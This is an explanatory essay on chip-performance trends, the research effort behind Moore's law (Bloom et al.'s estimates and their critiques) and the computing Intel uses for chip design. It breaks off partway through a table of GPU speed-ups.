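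They also explained why the slowdown encouraged specialised chips. When general-purpose processors improved by half or more every year, they soon overtook any chip built for a single task. Once progress slowed, a specialised chip kept its lead for long enough to repay the cost of designing it.

### Energy efficiency and AI chips

Gains in energy efficiency have slowed less than gains in density. TSMC's 2 nm process uses about 36% less power than N3E at the same speed, so it does 1.56 times as much work for the same energy. Designers can choose 18% higher speed instead, but they can't get both gains in full. But power per transistor has fallen more slowly than area since Dennard scaling broke down, and a dense chip may overheat if all its parts run at full speed. Greater efficiency per operation has not reduced the total power chips use. Nvidia's fastest datacenter chip used 171 watts in 2007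 and 1,100 watts in 2025.

That comparison comes from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which collected specifications for 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025. A GPU, or graphics processor, has thousands of small cores that work in parallel, which suits AI. It calculates faster when it uses fewer bits to represent each number, but this reduces precision.

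Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years for 32-bit numbers. For 64-bit numbers, which scientific computing often needs, doubling took 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on the type of chip. Memory size and the speed of moving data in and out of memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so processors increasingly have to wait for data. Prices doubled about every five years. Per dollar, 16-bit speed rose by 41% a year, but memory speed rose by only 8%.

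These rates include some gains that Nvidia can't repeat. Its chips had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so the study uses their 32-bit speed for the earlier years. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which multiply small grids of numbers at once. Together the two changes raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Without that jump, the growth rate for the fastest chips would drop from 69% a year to somewhat under 50%. Epoch AI, which covers a wider range of chips and treats tensor cores as a separate trend, found growth of only 36% a year. All these figures are based on theoretical peak speeds from specifications, which real programs rarely reach.

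Nvidia claims a much larger gain. "Huang's law", named after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, refers to a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024. The figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the P100 with 4-bit arithmetic on the B200. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the change of format accounts for a factor of about four. Another factor of two comes from skipping zeros in suitable data, and another from using two dies (separate pieces of silicon) instead of one. That leaves a factor of about 65, which is still impressive but includes the gain from tensor cores.

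### From the H200 to the B300

Comparing chips a single generation apart shows more clearly where the gains come from. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor design as the H100 of 2022, with more memory. The B300 followed in 2025. TSMC makes the H200 and the B300 with versions of its 5 nm process, so the transistors hardly shrank between them. The ratios below are based on speeds and price comparisons from Del Sozzo and colleagues, and on the H200's power rating of 700 watts.

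| Measure | B300 relative to H200 |
|---|---|
| Operations per second in each chip's fastest number format | 7.1 |
| Operations per second multiplied by bits per number | 3.5 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 2.3 |
| 8-bit operations per second per dollar | 1.7 |
| 8-bit operations per second per watt | 1.4 |
| 8-bit operations per second per die | 1.1 |

The top row compares 4-bit arithmetic on the B300 with 8-bit arithmetic on the H200. The B300 is 3.1 times as fast with 4 bits as with 8. Halving the bits normally doubles the speed, and the rest of the gain comes from extra circuits for 4-bit numbers. When both chips use 8 bits, the B300 is 2.3 times as fast as the H200. Most of that gain comes from packaging two dies as one chip, which also draws more power. Measured from the H100, the 8-bit gain amounts to a doubling every two and a half years.

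The specialisation has also made some calculations slower. Circuits for different number formats share limited space on a chip, and Nvidia cut back those for 64-bit arithmetic. AMD's best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64-bit arithmetic. An engineer whose physics simulation needs that precision would be better off with the older H100 than with the B300.

Chip performance has long depended on more than smaller transistors. In the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), Randall Isaac of IBM credited finer lithography with half the growth in the number of components on a chip. He attributed the rest equally to larger chips and to better devices and circuits. He credited traditional shrinking with only 20% of the improvement in the performance of whole computers. But some of the recent gains can't continue for long, because numbers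 with too few bits aren't useful and each extra die needs more silicon and power.

### Moore's law as a planned pace

At the symposium where Isaac spoke, Flamm suggested that Moore's law may have "happened because everyone believed it was going to happen." A new process needs lithography machines, chemicals, masks and design software from many companies, and a supplier that is ready two years early has nobody to sell to. A shared timetable, like the one described in the 2012 discussion, avoids that problem.

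This became formal in the early 1990s, when SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, sponsored a roadmap of what the industry would need and when. SEMATECH wanted to shorten the interval between nodes and help American companies compete. The roadmap later became international, and the interval fell from three years to two.

The acceleration fits the idea that better computers sped up chip research, since processors were also improving very quickly in the late 1990s, but there are other good explanations, including the roadmap. Intel had also fallen about three years behind the memory makers by 1991 and adopted new nodes every two years to catch up. Isaac added that the move to deep ultraviolet light, which prints finer patterns, had been easier than expected.

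Flamm believes that cheaper computers helped lower the cost of chips, but his price and cost data aren't enough to measure by how much. Companies working to an agreed date may use better tools to save money instead of finishing sooner. Similarly, a shortage of computing might have raised Intel's costs without delaying its chips.

Missed targets are more informative than met ones, because a plan can't make an impossible schedule work. The last international roadmap of the old kind appeared, incomplete, in 2012, and Intel abandoned its two-year cycle a few years later. TSMC still publishes its plans years ahead, now up to 2029, but it misses some dates. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that its A16 process, due in 2026, has slipped to 2027. Density growth has slowed even though chipmakers can buy far more computing than they could in the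 1990s. The extra computing, however much it helped, did not make up for the growing difficulty of shrinking transistors.

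## How much research each improvement has taken

While Moore's law held, chipmakers kept up with it by spending more and more on research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling the density of chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The same data imply that each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of density, a far better return than in the economy as a whole, though people often quote the 18-fold figure as evidence that good ideas are running out.

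### From research budgets to researchers

Nobody counted the people working on Moore's law, so Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) started from company accounts. Their working paper adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms from around the world and 11 firms that make manufacturing equipment. The list includes Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung, as well as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, which few people remember now but which mattered in the 1970s. Leaving out such firms would have understated the early research and exaggerated its growth. Intel, then three years old, accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971.

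They then divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result, called research effort, is the number of researchers the money could have hired. A budget of $10 million at a salary of $10,000 counts as 1,000 researchers, even if the company hired 600 people and spent the rest on equipment. Dividing by salaries removes the effect of rising pay. It also counts a less talented researcher as less than one full researcher, if companies pay less talented researchers less. The economists repeated the calculation with income per person instead of salaries and got similar results.

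*Eroom's law strikes again*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, looks at the same trend in money instead of people. The inflation-adjusted research spending needed to double processing power rose exponentially. The post attributes a small part of the rise to skilled people's rising wages, and most of it to the difficulty of improving an already very sophisticated technology.

Bloom and colleagues used the number of transistors on a processor as their measure of output. They assumed that this number doubled every two years throughout, rather than measuring its growth year by year. Doubling every two years is a 41% rise each year, which economists express as 35% because they treat growth as continuous (the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, and 0.69 / 2 = 0.35).

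Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or by 6.7% a year with continuous compounding. Transistor counts are assumed to have grown at a constant rate, so research productivity (the growth rate divided by effort) fell by the same factor, or roughly 7% a year, halving about every ten years.

### A formula for diminishing returns

Economists often describe this process with a formula that Charles Jones, one of the study's authors, introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion:

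growth rate of *A* = *θ* · *I*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is chip performance, measured by density or another measure, and *I* is the research input. The constant *θ* only sets the scale.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.75, they make progress only 1.7 times as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.

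The exponent *β* (beta) describes how much harder research becomes as chips improve. Each time *A* doubles, the growth produced by a given research effort falls by a factor of 2^*β*. If *β* were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep chips improving at a constant percentage rate forever.

When chips improve at a steady rate, the left side of the formula doesn't change, so the growing research input must exactly offset the growing difficulty. This requires *λ* times the growth rate of *I* to equal *β* times the growth rate of *A*. Rearranging gives the returns to research, *r*:

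*r* = *λ*/*β* = (growth rate of *A*) / (growth rate of *I*) = 35% / 6.7% ≈ 5

*r* is the number of times chip performance doubles for each doubling of research input in the long run. Counting the doublings directly gives the same answer. The transistor count doubled every two years, or 21.5 times in 43 years. An 18-fold rise in research input is 4.2 doublings, so *r* is 21.5 / 4.2, or about 5.

This is compatible with an 18-fold fall in productivity because there were so many doublings. If *λ* is 1, then *β* is 0.19, and each doubling of the transistor count made the next one only 14% harder, but 14% compounded over 21.5 doublings is a factor of 18.

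The formula also implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the transistor count would still have doubled about ten times by 2014. Progress would have slowed steadily, and by the end a single doubling would have taken almost eight years. On this estimate, the growth in research effort was responsible for about half the doublings that actually occurred.

If the industry suddenly doubled its research effort and then let it grow at the usual rate, the full gain of five doublings would take several decades to arrive. With *λ* equal to 1, chips would gain almost one extra doubling after two years and three extra doublings after ten. Progress would gradually slow again because the faster pace would use up the easier improvements sooner.

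### Chips compared with other fields

Bloom and colleagues made similar estimates for crops, medicine, listed companies and the whole American economy. The table gives the 2017 working paper's results for the cases where they could calculate *β*, assuming that *λ* is 1. The last column is 1/*β*.

| Field | Period | Research productivity, change per year | *β* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
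| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.1 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Sales of listed US companies | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, even though *β* is much lower for chips. Research productivity falls at roughly *β* times the growth rate of output. Transistor counts grew by 35% a year, so a *β* of just 0.2 produced a 7% annual fall. The economy's productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year, so a 5% annual fall required a *β* of more than 3. Doubling the transistor count made the next doubling 14% harder, while doubling the economy's productivity would make the next doubling about ten times as hard.

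Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies accepted falling research productivity in chips because demand for better chips grew so quickly. Chips are useful in almost every industry, so the next doubling was worth 18 times as much research effort.

The estimates for crops depend heavily on which research is included. Those in the table cover only breeding and genetic engineering. When the economists added research on pesticides and other crop protection, *β* for corn fell from 7.2 to 4.5, and research productivity for cotton rose over time. Productivity in medical research did not decline steadily either. For cancer, the years of life saved per publication rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

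The fields are not a random sample. In slides on the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2018) list others they considered, including aircraft speed, solar panels, the price of light and the cost of reading a human genome. They dropped these because they couldn't measure the research behind them. Cheaper lighting, for example, depended on better generators as well as better bulbs. Chips pose a similar problem because their progress also depends on advances in chemistry, optics and computing.

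### Which companies and which research

Large electronics companies do much research unrelated to fitting more transistors on a chip, so in their baseline Bloom and colleagues count all research by specialised chip firms but only a share of the research by conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. They estimated that share from the proportion of each conglomerate's patents that fell in the semiconductor category.

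A narrower measure applies the patent adjustment to every firm. This greatly changes the figure for Intel, whose semiconductor patents fell from 75% of its total in the early years to 8% by 2010. In other versions, the economists gave half weight to conglomerates and to newer firms that mostly make memory or chips for televisions and cars. The table shows how much research effort rose in each version. The last column is the 35% growth in transistor counts divided by the growth in effort.

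| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Baseline, some firms at half weight | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Semiconductor share of every firm | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| Semiconductor share, some firms at half weight | 11-fold | 6.2 |
| Semiconductor share of Intel only | 347-fold | 2.5 |

The figure for Intel alone mostly reflects Intel's growth from a tiny company into a very large one. In 1971 Intel relied on an industry whose research budget was 250 times its own, so Intel's spending is a poor measure of what progress cost at the time. In the other versions, *r* is between about 4.6 and 7.2.

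The narrow measure may leave out too much, because patents on the layout of a processor's logic usually fall under computing, not semiconductor devices. Intel's falling share may therefore partly reflect a shift from process research to design. Excluding design research is reasonable when studying transistor density, but not when studying the performance of whole chips.

The main estimate also changed between drafts. An abstract from early 2017, quoted in Wit and Wisdom of Engineer's *Report from NBER* (2017), put the rise at more than 75-fold, which would make *r* about 3.5. The direction of the result was the same in each draft, but an estimate that can change this much is only accurate to within a factor of about two.

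The blog Nintil reexamined the study's data and questioned its choice of firms. Broadcom and Analog Devices, for example, spend a lot on research but are not known for record transistor counts. Intel spent by far the most, so the apparent decline might have been specific to Intel. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold and AMD's only 2.4-fold. Yet by Nintil's figures, AMD's processors became six times as fast between 2016 and 2020, while Intel's became 1.5 times as fast.

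The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair to Intel. AMD no longer ran its own factories, so TSMC paid for much of the research behind AMD's chips. AMD also started from a weak position and could learn from what Intel had already done. Nintil acknowledges both points. Still, some of the measured decline plausibly came from one large company becoming worse at research, and not from harder problems.

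Nintil then left out chip designers and counted only TSMC and the equipment makers. Their research spending rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015. Dividing that spending by salaries gives an 8-fold rise in research effort, and adjusting for consumer prices instead gives a similar figure. Nintil concluded that the study's result stands, because the narrow measure also rose 8-fold.

The match is a coincidence, however, because the narrow measure took 43 years to rise 8-fold and Nintil's took only 20. Effort by TSMC and its suppliers thus grew by over 10% a year, which gives an *r* of about 3.3 if transistor counts kept doubling every two years. This is probably too low, for the same reason as the figure for Intel. TSMC was only eight years old in 1995, and its growth partly replaced research that other chipmakers used to do themselves.

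### Could the decline disappear?

The most thorough critique of the study is *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues. They call it extremely unlikely that research productivity in chips stayed constant, but they argue that the estimated 18-fold decline isn't robust because a few plausible assumptions are enough to remove it.

Guzey and colleagues start with the narrow measure, which reduces the rise in research effort from a factor of 18 to a factor of 8. They then suppose that half the remaining semiconductor research is about products such as solar cells and sensors, which reduces the factor to 4. Next they suppose that the most gifted engineers moved into software, so the typical chip researcher fell from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%. Studies of mathematically gifted American students found that those in the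 top 0.25% were 6 to 18 times as likely as those just inside the top 1% to reach milestones such as a patent or a science doctorate. Guzey and colleagues infer that the average researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, which reduces the factor to 1, meaning no rise in effort. Finally, they suppose that large, ageing companies make research twice as hard, and conclude that ideas could have become twice as easy to find.

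Only the step from 18 to 8 uses data on chip companies. The adjustment for other products is reasonable, although nobody knows whether the factor should be 2. The adjustment for talent is much weaker because dividing spending by salaries already partly accounts for talent. Companies may not pay researchers in proportion to their ability, as Guzey and colleagues point out, but the mismatch would have to be very large to hide a fourfold decline.

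If bureaucracy at ageing companies makes researchers half as productive, research productivity has still fallen, though not because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The cause matters for policy, since better management could reverse the decline. It matters less for someone who wants to know how much research the next doubling will take at existing companies.

In a reply that Guzey and colleagues published with their critique, the economists asked whether anyone really believes that the worldwide number of researchers on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005. The economist Matt Clancy answers the complaint about mismeasurement in a similar way in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. He accepts that chip research has many aims besides adding transistors, but argues that for productivity to have been constant, the share of research devoted to adding transistors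 would have had to fall from 100% to about 5%.

Intel's semiconductor patents did fall almost that steeply, from 75% to 8%. But the narrow measure already adjusts for such changes at every firm and still shows an 8-fold rise in effort. Guzey and colleagues are right that 18-fold is too precise, and a rise of about 4-fold is possible, but a constant amount of research is very hard to reconcile with the data.

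A smaller decline would also mean a higher *r*. If relevant effort had risen only fourfold, it would have grown by 3.2% a year and *r* would be almost 11. So critics who think the study exaggerates diminishing returns are implicitly arguing that the returns to chip research were higher than usually estimated.

In the 2018 slides, Bloom and colleagues also measured output by the growth of the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials, instead of by the transistor count. With this measure, research productivity fell 5-fold under the narrow definition of research and 11-fold under the broad one.

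The assumed 35% growth is open to question. Transistor counts rose partly because chips became larger, and Intel's figures for 2002–2012 imply that density doubled only about every three years. If density had grown at that rate (about 24% a year) throughout, *r* would be 3.6.

### Percentages or transistors

Another objection is that the study defines an idea as something that improves chips by a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues calculate that the number of transistors added each year was more than a million times greater in 2014 than in 1971. If an idea is instead something that adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold rather than falling 18-fold.

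Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* puts the objection more intuitively. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as when they started. The next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density, while the first added an amount equal to the original density. The post, which discusses a 25-fold increase in researchers instead of an 18-fold one, argues that an increase of that size is unsurprising for such a step.

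Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit, and write that a more accurate title might have been "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" Guzey and colleagues accept that this would have been a reasonable question, but object to the study's broader claims about ideas, especially because Bloom's team measured medical progress in years of life saved and not in percentages.

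Clancy defends measuring progress as percentage growth because that is what people care about. Buyers expect computers to become twice as fast every few years, not to gain the same number of transistors each year as they did in 1971. He also points out that growth models in which research adds a fixed amount each year can still predict steady percentage growth, because researchers' equipment improves along with everything else.

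The 18-fold fall and the 64,000-fold rise describe the same curve, and the choice of unit doesn't affect *r*, which compares doublings of performance with doublings of effort. Multiplying both sides of the law of motion by *A* gives the absolute gain per year, which is proportional to *I*^*λ* · *A*^(1−*β*). With *β* at about 0.2, a researcher's absolute contribution grows almost in line with chip performance.

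### Why a ratio of growth rates can mislead

Erdil and colleagues call dividing one growth rate by another the "naive method". It is exact when performance and research input both grow at steady exponential rates, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

They tested it on Stockfish, a free chess program. They measured research input by the number of tests the developers' system completed each day, and output by the reduction in computing needed to reach a given level of play. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio gives an *r* of 2.4. A statistical model fitted to the ups and downs of both series gave 0.83. Part of the difficulty in estimating *r* was a sudden jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to the program.

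The simple ratio is probably less misleading for chips, which improved much more smoothly than Stockfish. But some of that smoothness comes from Bloom and colleagues' assumption that transistor counts grew at a constant rate, so their data can't show whether chips improved faster in the years after companies increased their research. The data give the ratio of *λ* to *β* but not the value of either one.

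For this reason, duplicated work has little effect on *r*. When Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation with *λ* at 0.75 instead of 1, the estimated decline in research productivity went from 6.8% to 5.1% a year. But *β* shrank in the same proportion as *λ*, so *r* stayed at about 5. Duplication would matter in an emergency programme that doubled the number of researchers in a year, since the immediate speedup depends on *λ* alone.

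The data might even be compatible with a *λ* of zero, meaning that the measured research had no effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues tested this for the American economy, for which Bloom and colleagues had 67 years of data, and couldn't rule out zero. The number of researchers had risen so smoothly alongside productivity that the 67 observations were only about as useful as three for separating *λ* from *β*. Erdil and colleagues say a similar criticism applies to the other fields that Bloom and colleagues studied.

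Nobody seriously thinks chips would have improved without research, so zero isn't a realistic value for *λ*. A more serious concern is that measured spending may poorly reflect the research that mattered. If the relevant research grew at half the measured rate, *r* would be twice as high. Statistical analysis can't resolve this when both series are nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

Erdil and colleagues also warn that research spending may respond to progress as well as cause it. In the chip industry it almost certainly did, because companies spent what they needed to keep to a shared timetable. Progress would then look steady and unaffected by effort, even if cutting effort would have delayed it. The ratio of 35% to 6.7% is therefore best understood as a measure of the research needed to keep to the timetable. Using it to predict what would have happened at another level of spending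 requires trusting the formula.

### Density and design costs after 2014

The study's spending data end in 2014, just as the steady doubling was breaking down. Between TSMC's 5 nm and 2 nm processes, logic density grew by about 12% a year, roughly a third of the rate Bloom and colleagues assumed. Even if research effort had not grown since 2014, research productivity measured by logic density would have fallen by another two-thirds.

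Under the law of motion, density would have kept growing at 35% a year if effort had kept growing at 6.7% and *r* had stayed the same. The slowdown therefore means that either effort grew more slowly or *r* fell as transistors approached their physical limits. If *r* were still 5, density growth of 12% a year would mean effort grew only about 2.3% a year. That seems low for an industry with rising design costs, so *r* has probably been below 5 for recent improvements in density.

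Growth in other measures of output has slowed less. The number of transistors per chip, which is the measure the study uses, has grown faster than density because manufacturers now package several pieces of silicon as one chip. The 41% annual gain in 16-bit speed per dollar for Nvidia's AI chips amounts to a doubling every two years. Someone who defines *A* as the price-performance of AI chips could reasonably conclude that progress has not slowed, although some of that gain came from changes Nvidia can't repeat.

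Design costs are another measure of recent research effort, though they cover individual chips and not the whole industry. Mask prices have risen steeply, and a new leading-edge chip now costs $400 million or more to develop. These figures exaggerate the growth in difficulty, because a modern chip does far more than an old one and a company may develop fewer chips.

Wong and colleagues' estimates allow for the growing complexity of chips. Complexity rises by 50% a year and design effort per chip by 25%, so complexity doubles 1.8 times for each doubling of effort. This is much less than 5, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because complexity isn't the same as transistor count, and the effort here covers only the design of one chip.

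By the same figures, if better tools had not made design teams more productive, effort would have had to grow by 50% a year, and each doubling of effort would have produced only one doubling of complexity.

### Faster computers as an uncounted input

Erdil and colleagues list better equipment among the inputs that such estimates can miss. Bloom and colleagues count companies' spending on computers because it is part of research budgets. But they convert this spending into salaries, so they don't count how much more powerful the computers became.

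Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on research, including $10 million on computers, and a researcher earns $100,000 a year. Dividing spending by salary gives a research effort of 1,000. Ten years later, salaries and all of the company's spending have doubled, so its effort is still 1,000. But if a dollar now buys a hundred times as much computing, the $20 million the company spends on computers buys 200 times as much computing power as the original $10 million did.

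Clancy describes this as the difference between research effort and research resources. The same effort produces more when people have faster computers, better instruments and more knowledge. The models that Bloom and colleagues set out to test partly account for this. They assume that equipment becomes better or cheaper as the economy grows, just enough for a constant number of researchers to sustain constant percentage growth. Research productivity in chips fell despite better or cheaper equipment.

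Computers improved much faster than the overall economy, however, so chip researchers' equipment probably improved by more than the models allow for. To the extent that better equipment helped, it offset some of the added difficulty, so the underlying problems became more than 18 times as hard. Bloom and colleagues make the same argument about ideas borrowed from other fields. Outside help raises measured productivity, so it can't explain a fall in productivity unless there was more of it in the early years.

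Nintil admits to having no good explanation for why the difficulty of research should grow faster than the power of its tools. Particle colliders are harder to build than the equipment in Marie Curie's laboratory, but today's physicists have computers and materials that Curie lacked. For chips, the data show only the net result, in which difficulty grew faster than whatever the tools contributed.

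The omission makes *r* look too high, because dividing 35% by 6.7% attributes the computers' contribution to the researchers. If the combined input of people and computing power had grown by 10% a year, for example, *r* would be 3.5 instead of 5. The right correction depends on how much of the research relies on computing, which can't be determined from a company's total research budget.

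## How much computing chip design uses and what newer machines change

According to Intel's published records, the computing capacity of the machines its chip designers use grew by about 30% a year between 2009 and 2024. By comparison, Bloom and colleagues estimate that the industry's research effort grew by 6.7% a year up to 2014. Most of Intel's extra capacity came from using more processor cores, and only a little from faster ones.

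### Fifteen years of calculation in a day

In the 2016 commentary in HPCwire, two senior Intel engineers, Mark Stettler and Shesha Krishnapura, reported that the company's computing capacity for chip design had grown 46-fold since 2004. By 2016, Intel had about 130,000 servers for this work, with up to a million cores in total.

Device simulation was one reason for the growth. Until about 2005, engineers could model a transistor in two dimensions, divide it into small blocks and apply classical physics. A desktop workstation solved the equations in minutes or hours. Newer transistors are three-dimensional, and in the smallest ones a single stray atom can disturb the current, so engineers have to simulate every atom with quantum mechanics.

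Such a simulation typically produces a curve showing how the current through the transistor changes with the voltage. In one of Stettler and Krishnapura's examples, calculating ten points on the curve would take nearly 15 years on a single core but takes about a day on 20,000 cores.

If the work had divided perfectly, 20,000 cores would have needed about a quarter of a day (15 × 365 / 20,000 = 0.27). The cluster wasted almost three-quarters of its theoretical speed, but it was still about 5,500 times as fast as one core. No single processor of the time could have come close. For this kind of work, Jed Harris was too pessimistic when he said that Intel couldn't generally make up for slower processors by using more of them. But adding cores is inefficient, and a team whose cores were half as fast might need far more than twice as many.

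The cluster that Intel built for these simulations of future transistors had 31,104 cores and ranked 81st among the world's fastest supercomputers in June 2015. The cluster's processors came from Intel's 22 nm process, one node behind the 14 nm process that Intel had introduced the year before.

Stettler and Krishnapura call such supercomputers indispensable, but they also use their commentary to promote a new Intel system for building them. Given the physics, these simulations plausibly need thousands of cores, but Stettler and Krishnapura don't say how much later Intel's transistors would have arrived without the simulations.

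### More cores rather than faster ones

Nine years later, *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy* (Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues, 2025) reported annual figures for Intel's design computers. It measures capacity by how much design work the machines can complete. The last two columns of the table are relative to 2009.

| Year | Servers | Cores | Capacity | Capacity per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 56,000 | 270,000 | 1 | 1 |
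| 2012 | 39,000 | 450,000 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2014 | 74,000 | 690,000 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 2018 | 228,000 | 1.6 million | 14 | 2.3 |
| 2024 | 439,000 | 5.9 million | 51 | 2.4 |

Between 2009 and 2012, Intel got rid of almost a third of its design servers and still nearly tripled its capacity, because the new ones were much better. Since then, capacity has grown 19-fold, mostly because the number of cores has grown 13-fold. Capacity per core has risen by only about 50%, and it hardly changed after 2018, probably partly because Intel buys many processors with a large number of slower cores, which suit bulk work.

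These figures allow a rough answer to Yudkowsky's question about ten-year-old computers, at least for the past decade. An average core in 2014 did about 84% as much design work as one in 2024, so Intel could have matched its 2024 capacity with about a fifth more cores of the 2014 kind. Yudkowsky had assumed a hundredfold difference between the computers of 1998 and 2008.

Design computing would have been more expensive on older cores. Each unit cost about seven times as much in 2014 as in 2024, counting servers, storage, networks, buildings and staff. Newer processors put more cores on each chip, so a company gets more cores for its money. From 2010 to 2024, Intel's design capacity grew 35-fold while its spending on design data centres rose by only 33%. Better management accounts for some of this. For example, Intel keeps a server's fans, power supplies and cables when it replaces the processor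 and memory, which saves at least 44% of the cost of a new server.

Krishnapura and colleagues expect demand for computing to keep growing by 30–40% a year. Intel's designers now run more than 308 million jobs a week, each lasting from a few seconds to several days. Computing capacity for tape-out, when software turns finished layouts into instructions for making masks, has grown fastest. It rose 631-fold between 2005 and 2024, or by 40% a year.

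Other companies' figures are less complete. Nvidia, which sells GPUs meant to replace the processors used for computational lithography, says the leading chip factories together use tens of billions of processor-hours a year on this work, and that a typical set of masks takes 30 million hours or more. At the low end, ten billion hours a year would keep more than a million processors running continuously.

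### Computing's share of the research budget

Intel spent 2.1% of its revenue in 2024 on all its information technology, from laptops to factory computers, according to its IT department's annual report (Intel, 2025). It spent about $16.5 billion, or 31% of revenue, on research that year, according to its accounts. Even if the whole IT budget had gone to chip design, it would have equalled only about 7% of research spending.

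Licences for chip design software may cost more than the machines that run it. The Intel engineer Shaji Achuthan writes in *Optimizing Electronic Design Automation (EDA) Cost* that the company typically spends about $4 on licences for every $1 on servers. Servers make up just over a third of the cost of Intel's design data centres, so the licences cost about 1.4 times as much as the data centres. If the licences are not already included in the IT budget, computing and design software together amount to at most about a sixth of research spending.

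Yudkowsky was therefore right to guess that computing is a small part of Intel's spending, but it is small only at current prices. At 2014 costs, the machines Intel used in 2024 could have cost as much as half of its research budget instead of at most 7%. The real figure would be lower, because much of the IT budget is unrelated to design.

### The same jobs on older and newer servers

A white paper by Intel (2024) gives the most useful direct comparison. Engineers ran five real design jobs on several generations of servers, using the same software. The older server in the table has 14 nm processors from 2020. The two newer ones have 2023 processors made with Intel 7, a refined version of Intel's 10 nm process. One has the same number of cores as the old server, and the other has twice as many.

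| Job | 2020 server, 32 cores | 2023 server, 32 cores | 2023 server, 64 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic simulation | 1 h 10 min | 59 min | 33 min |
| Small check of layout rules | 1 h 16 min | 53 min | 34 min |
| Large check of layout rules | 3 h 50 min | 2 h 41 min | 1 h 36 min |
| Timing analysis | 3 h 26 min | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 33 min |
| Power-noise analysis | 7 h 37 min | 5 h 10 min | 5 h 7 min |

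With the same number of cores, the newer server was 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. Logic simulation, the main tool of verification, sped up the least. Doubling the cores almost halved the time for simulation and the layout checks, which are easy to divide among cores. It barely affected timing analysis, which can use at most 32 threads (streams of instructions that run in parallel), or power-noise analysis, which ran as a single job. Intel's engineers say design jobs rarely benefit from more than 32 threads.

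A company could therefore get the same result for simulation and layout checks by running more of the 2020 servers. The other two jobs would take a little longer on the older servers. An engineer who starts a power-noise analysis in the evening has the result by morning on either machine. If a project needed 50 such runs one after another, the newer server would save about five days.

In the 2000s, Intel more directly compared using newer machines with using more machines. Nallapa, Austin and colleagues (2009), in *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings*, report that 30 servers with 2006 processors finished a lithography calculation in 11 minutes 41 seconds, while six servers with 2009 processors took 10 minutes 25 seconds. The comparison is approximate because the engineers split the two runs into different numbers of jobs, but five old servers could evidently replace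 one new one. The 30 old servers drew 9,360 watts, over four times the 2,250 watts drawn by the six new ones.

A fivefold gain per server in three years is much larger than anything in the 2020–2023 comparison. In a longer comparison, which Intel published when its 2017 Xeon processors were new, a server with 48 cores was up to 24 times as fast on design work as a 2006 server with four. Most of that gain came from having twelve times as many cores, since each core was only about twice as fast.

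Managing existing machines well can help as much as buying new ones. Krishnapura and colleagues say that faster local disks, better scheduling and similar changes let designers run up to 49% more jobs on the same computing capacity, which is about equal to the best gain per core in the table.

In July 2026, Nvidia announced results from testing Vera, its newest general-purpose processor, on the work of designing its next chips. Vera ran logic simulation and formal verification, the checking of designs by mathematical proof, up to 1.5 times as fast as a processor that Nvidia doesn't name. Other jobs gained less. This is a feedback loop, as Nvidia says, "with each generation helping build the next", but a gain of up to 1.5 times in part of the work is modest.

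### Moving design software to graphics processors

Some jobs, such as circuit simulation, gain much more when engineers move them from general-purpose processors (CPUs) to GPUs. Circuit simulation calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit, in far more detail than logic simulation. The table lists recent results, with users' measurements first.

| Job | Before | After | Speed-up | Who reported it |
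|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit simulation for a data-connection chip | CPUs | Nvidia B200 GPUs | 3.5 | Astera Labs, a chip designer |
| Simulation of a material with about 25,000 atoms | CPUs | Nvidia GPUs | 8 | Applied Materials, an equipment maker |
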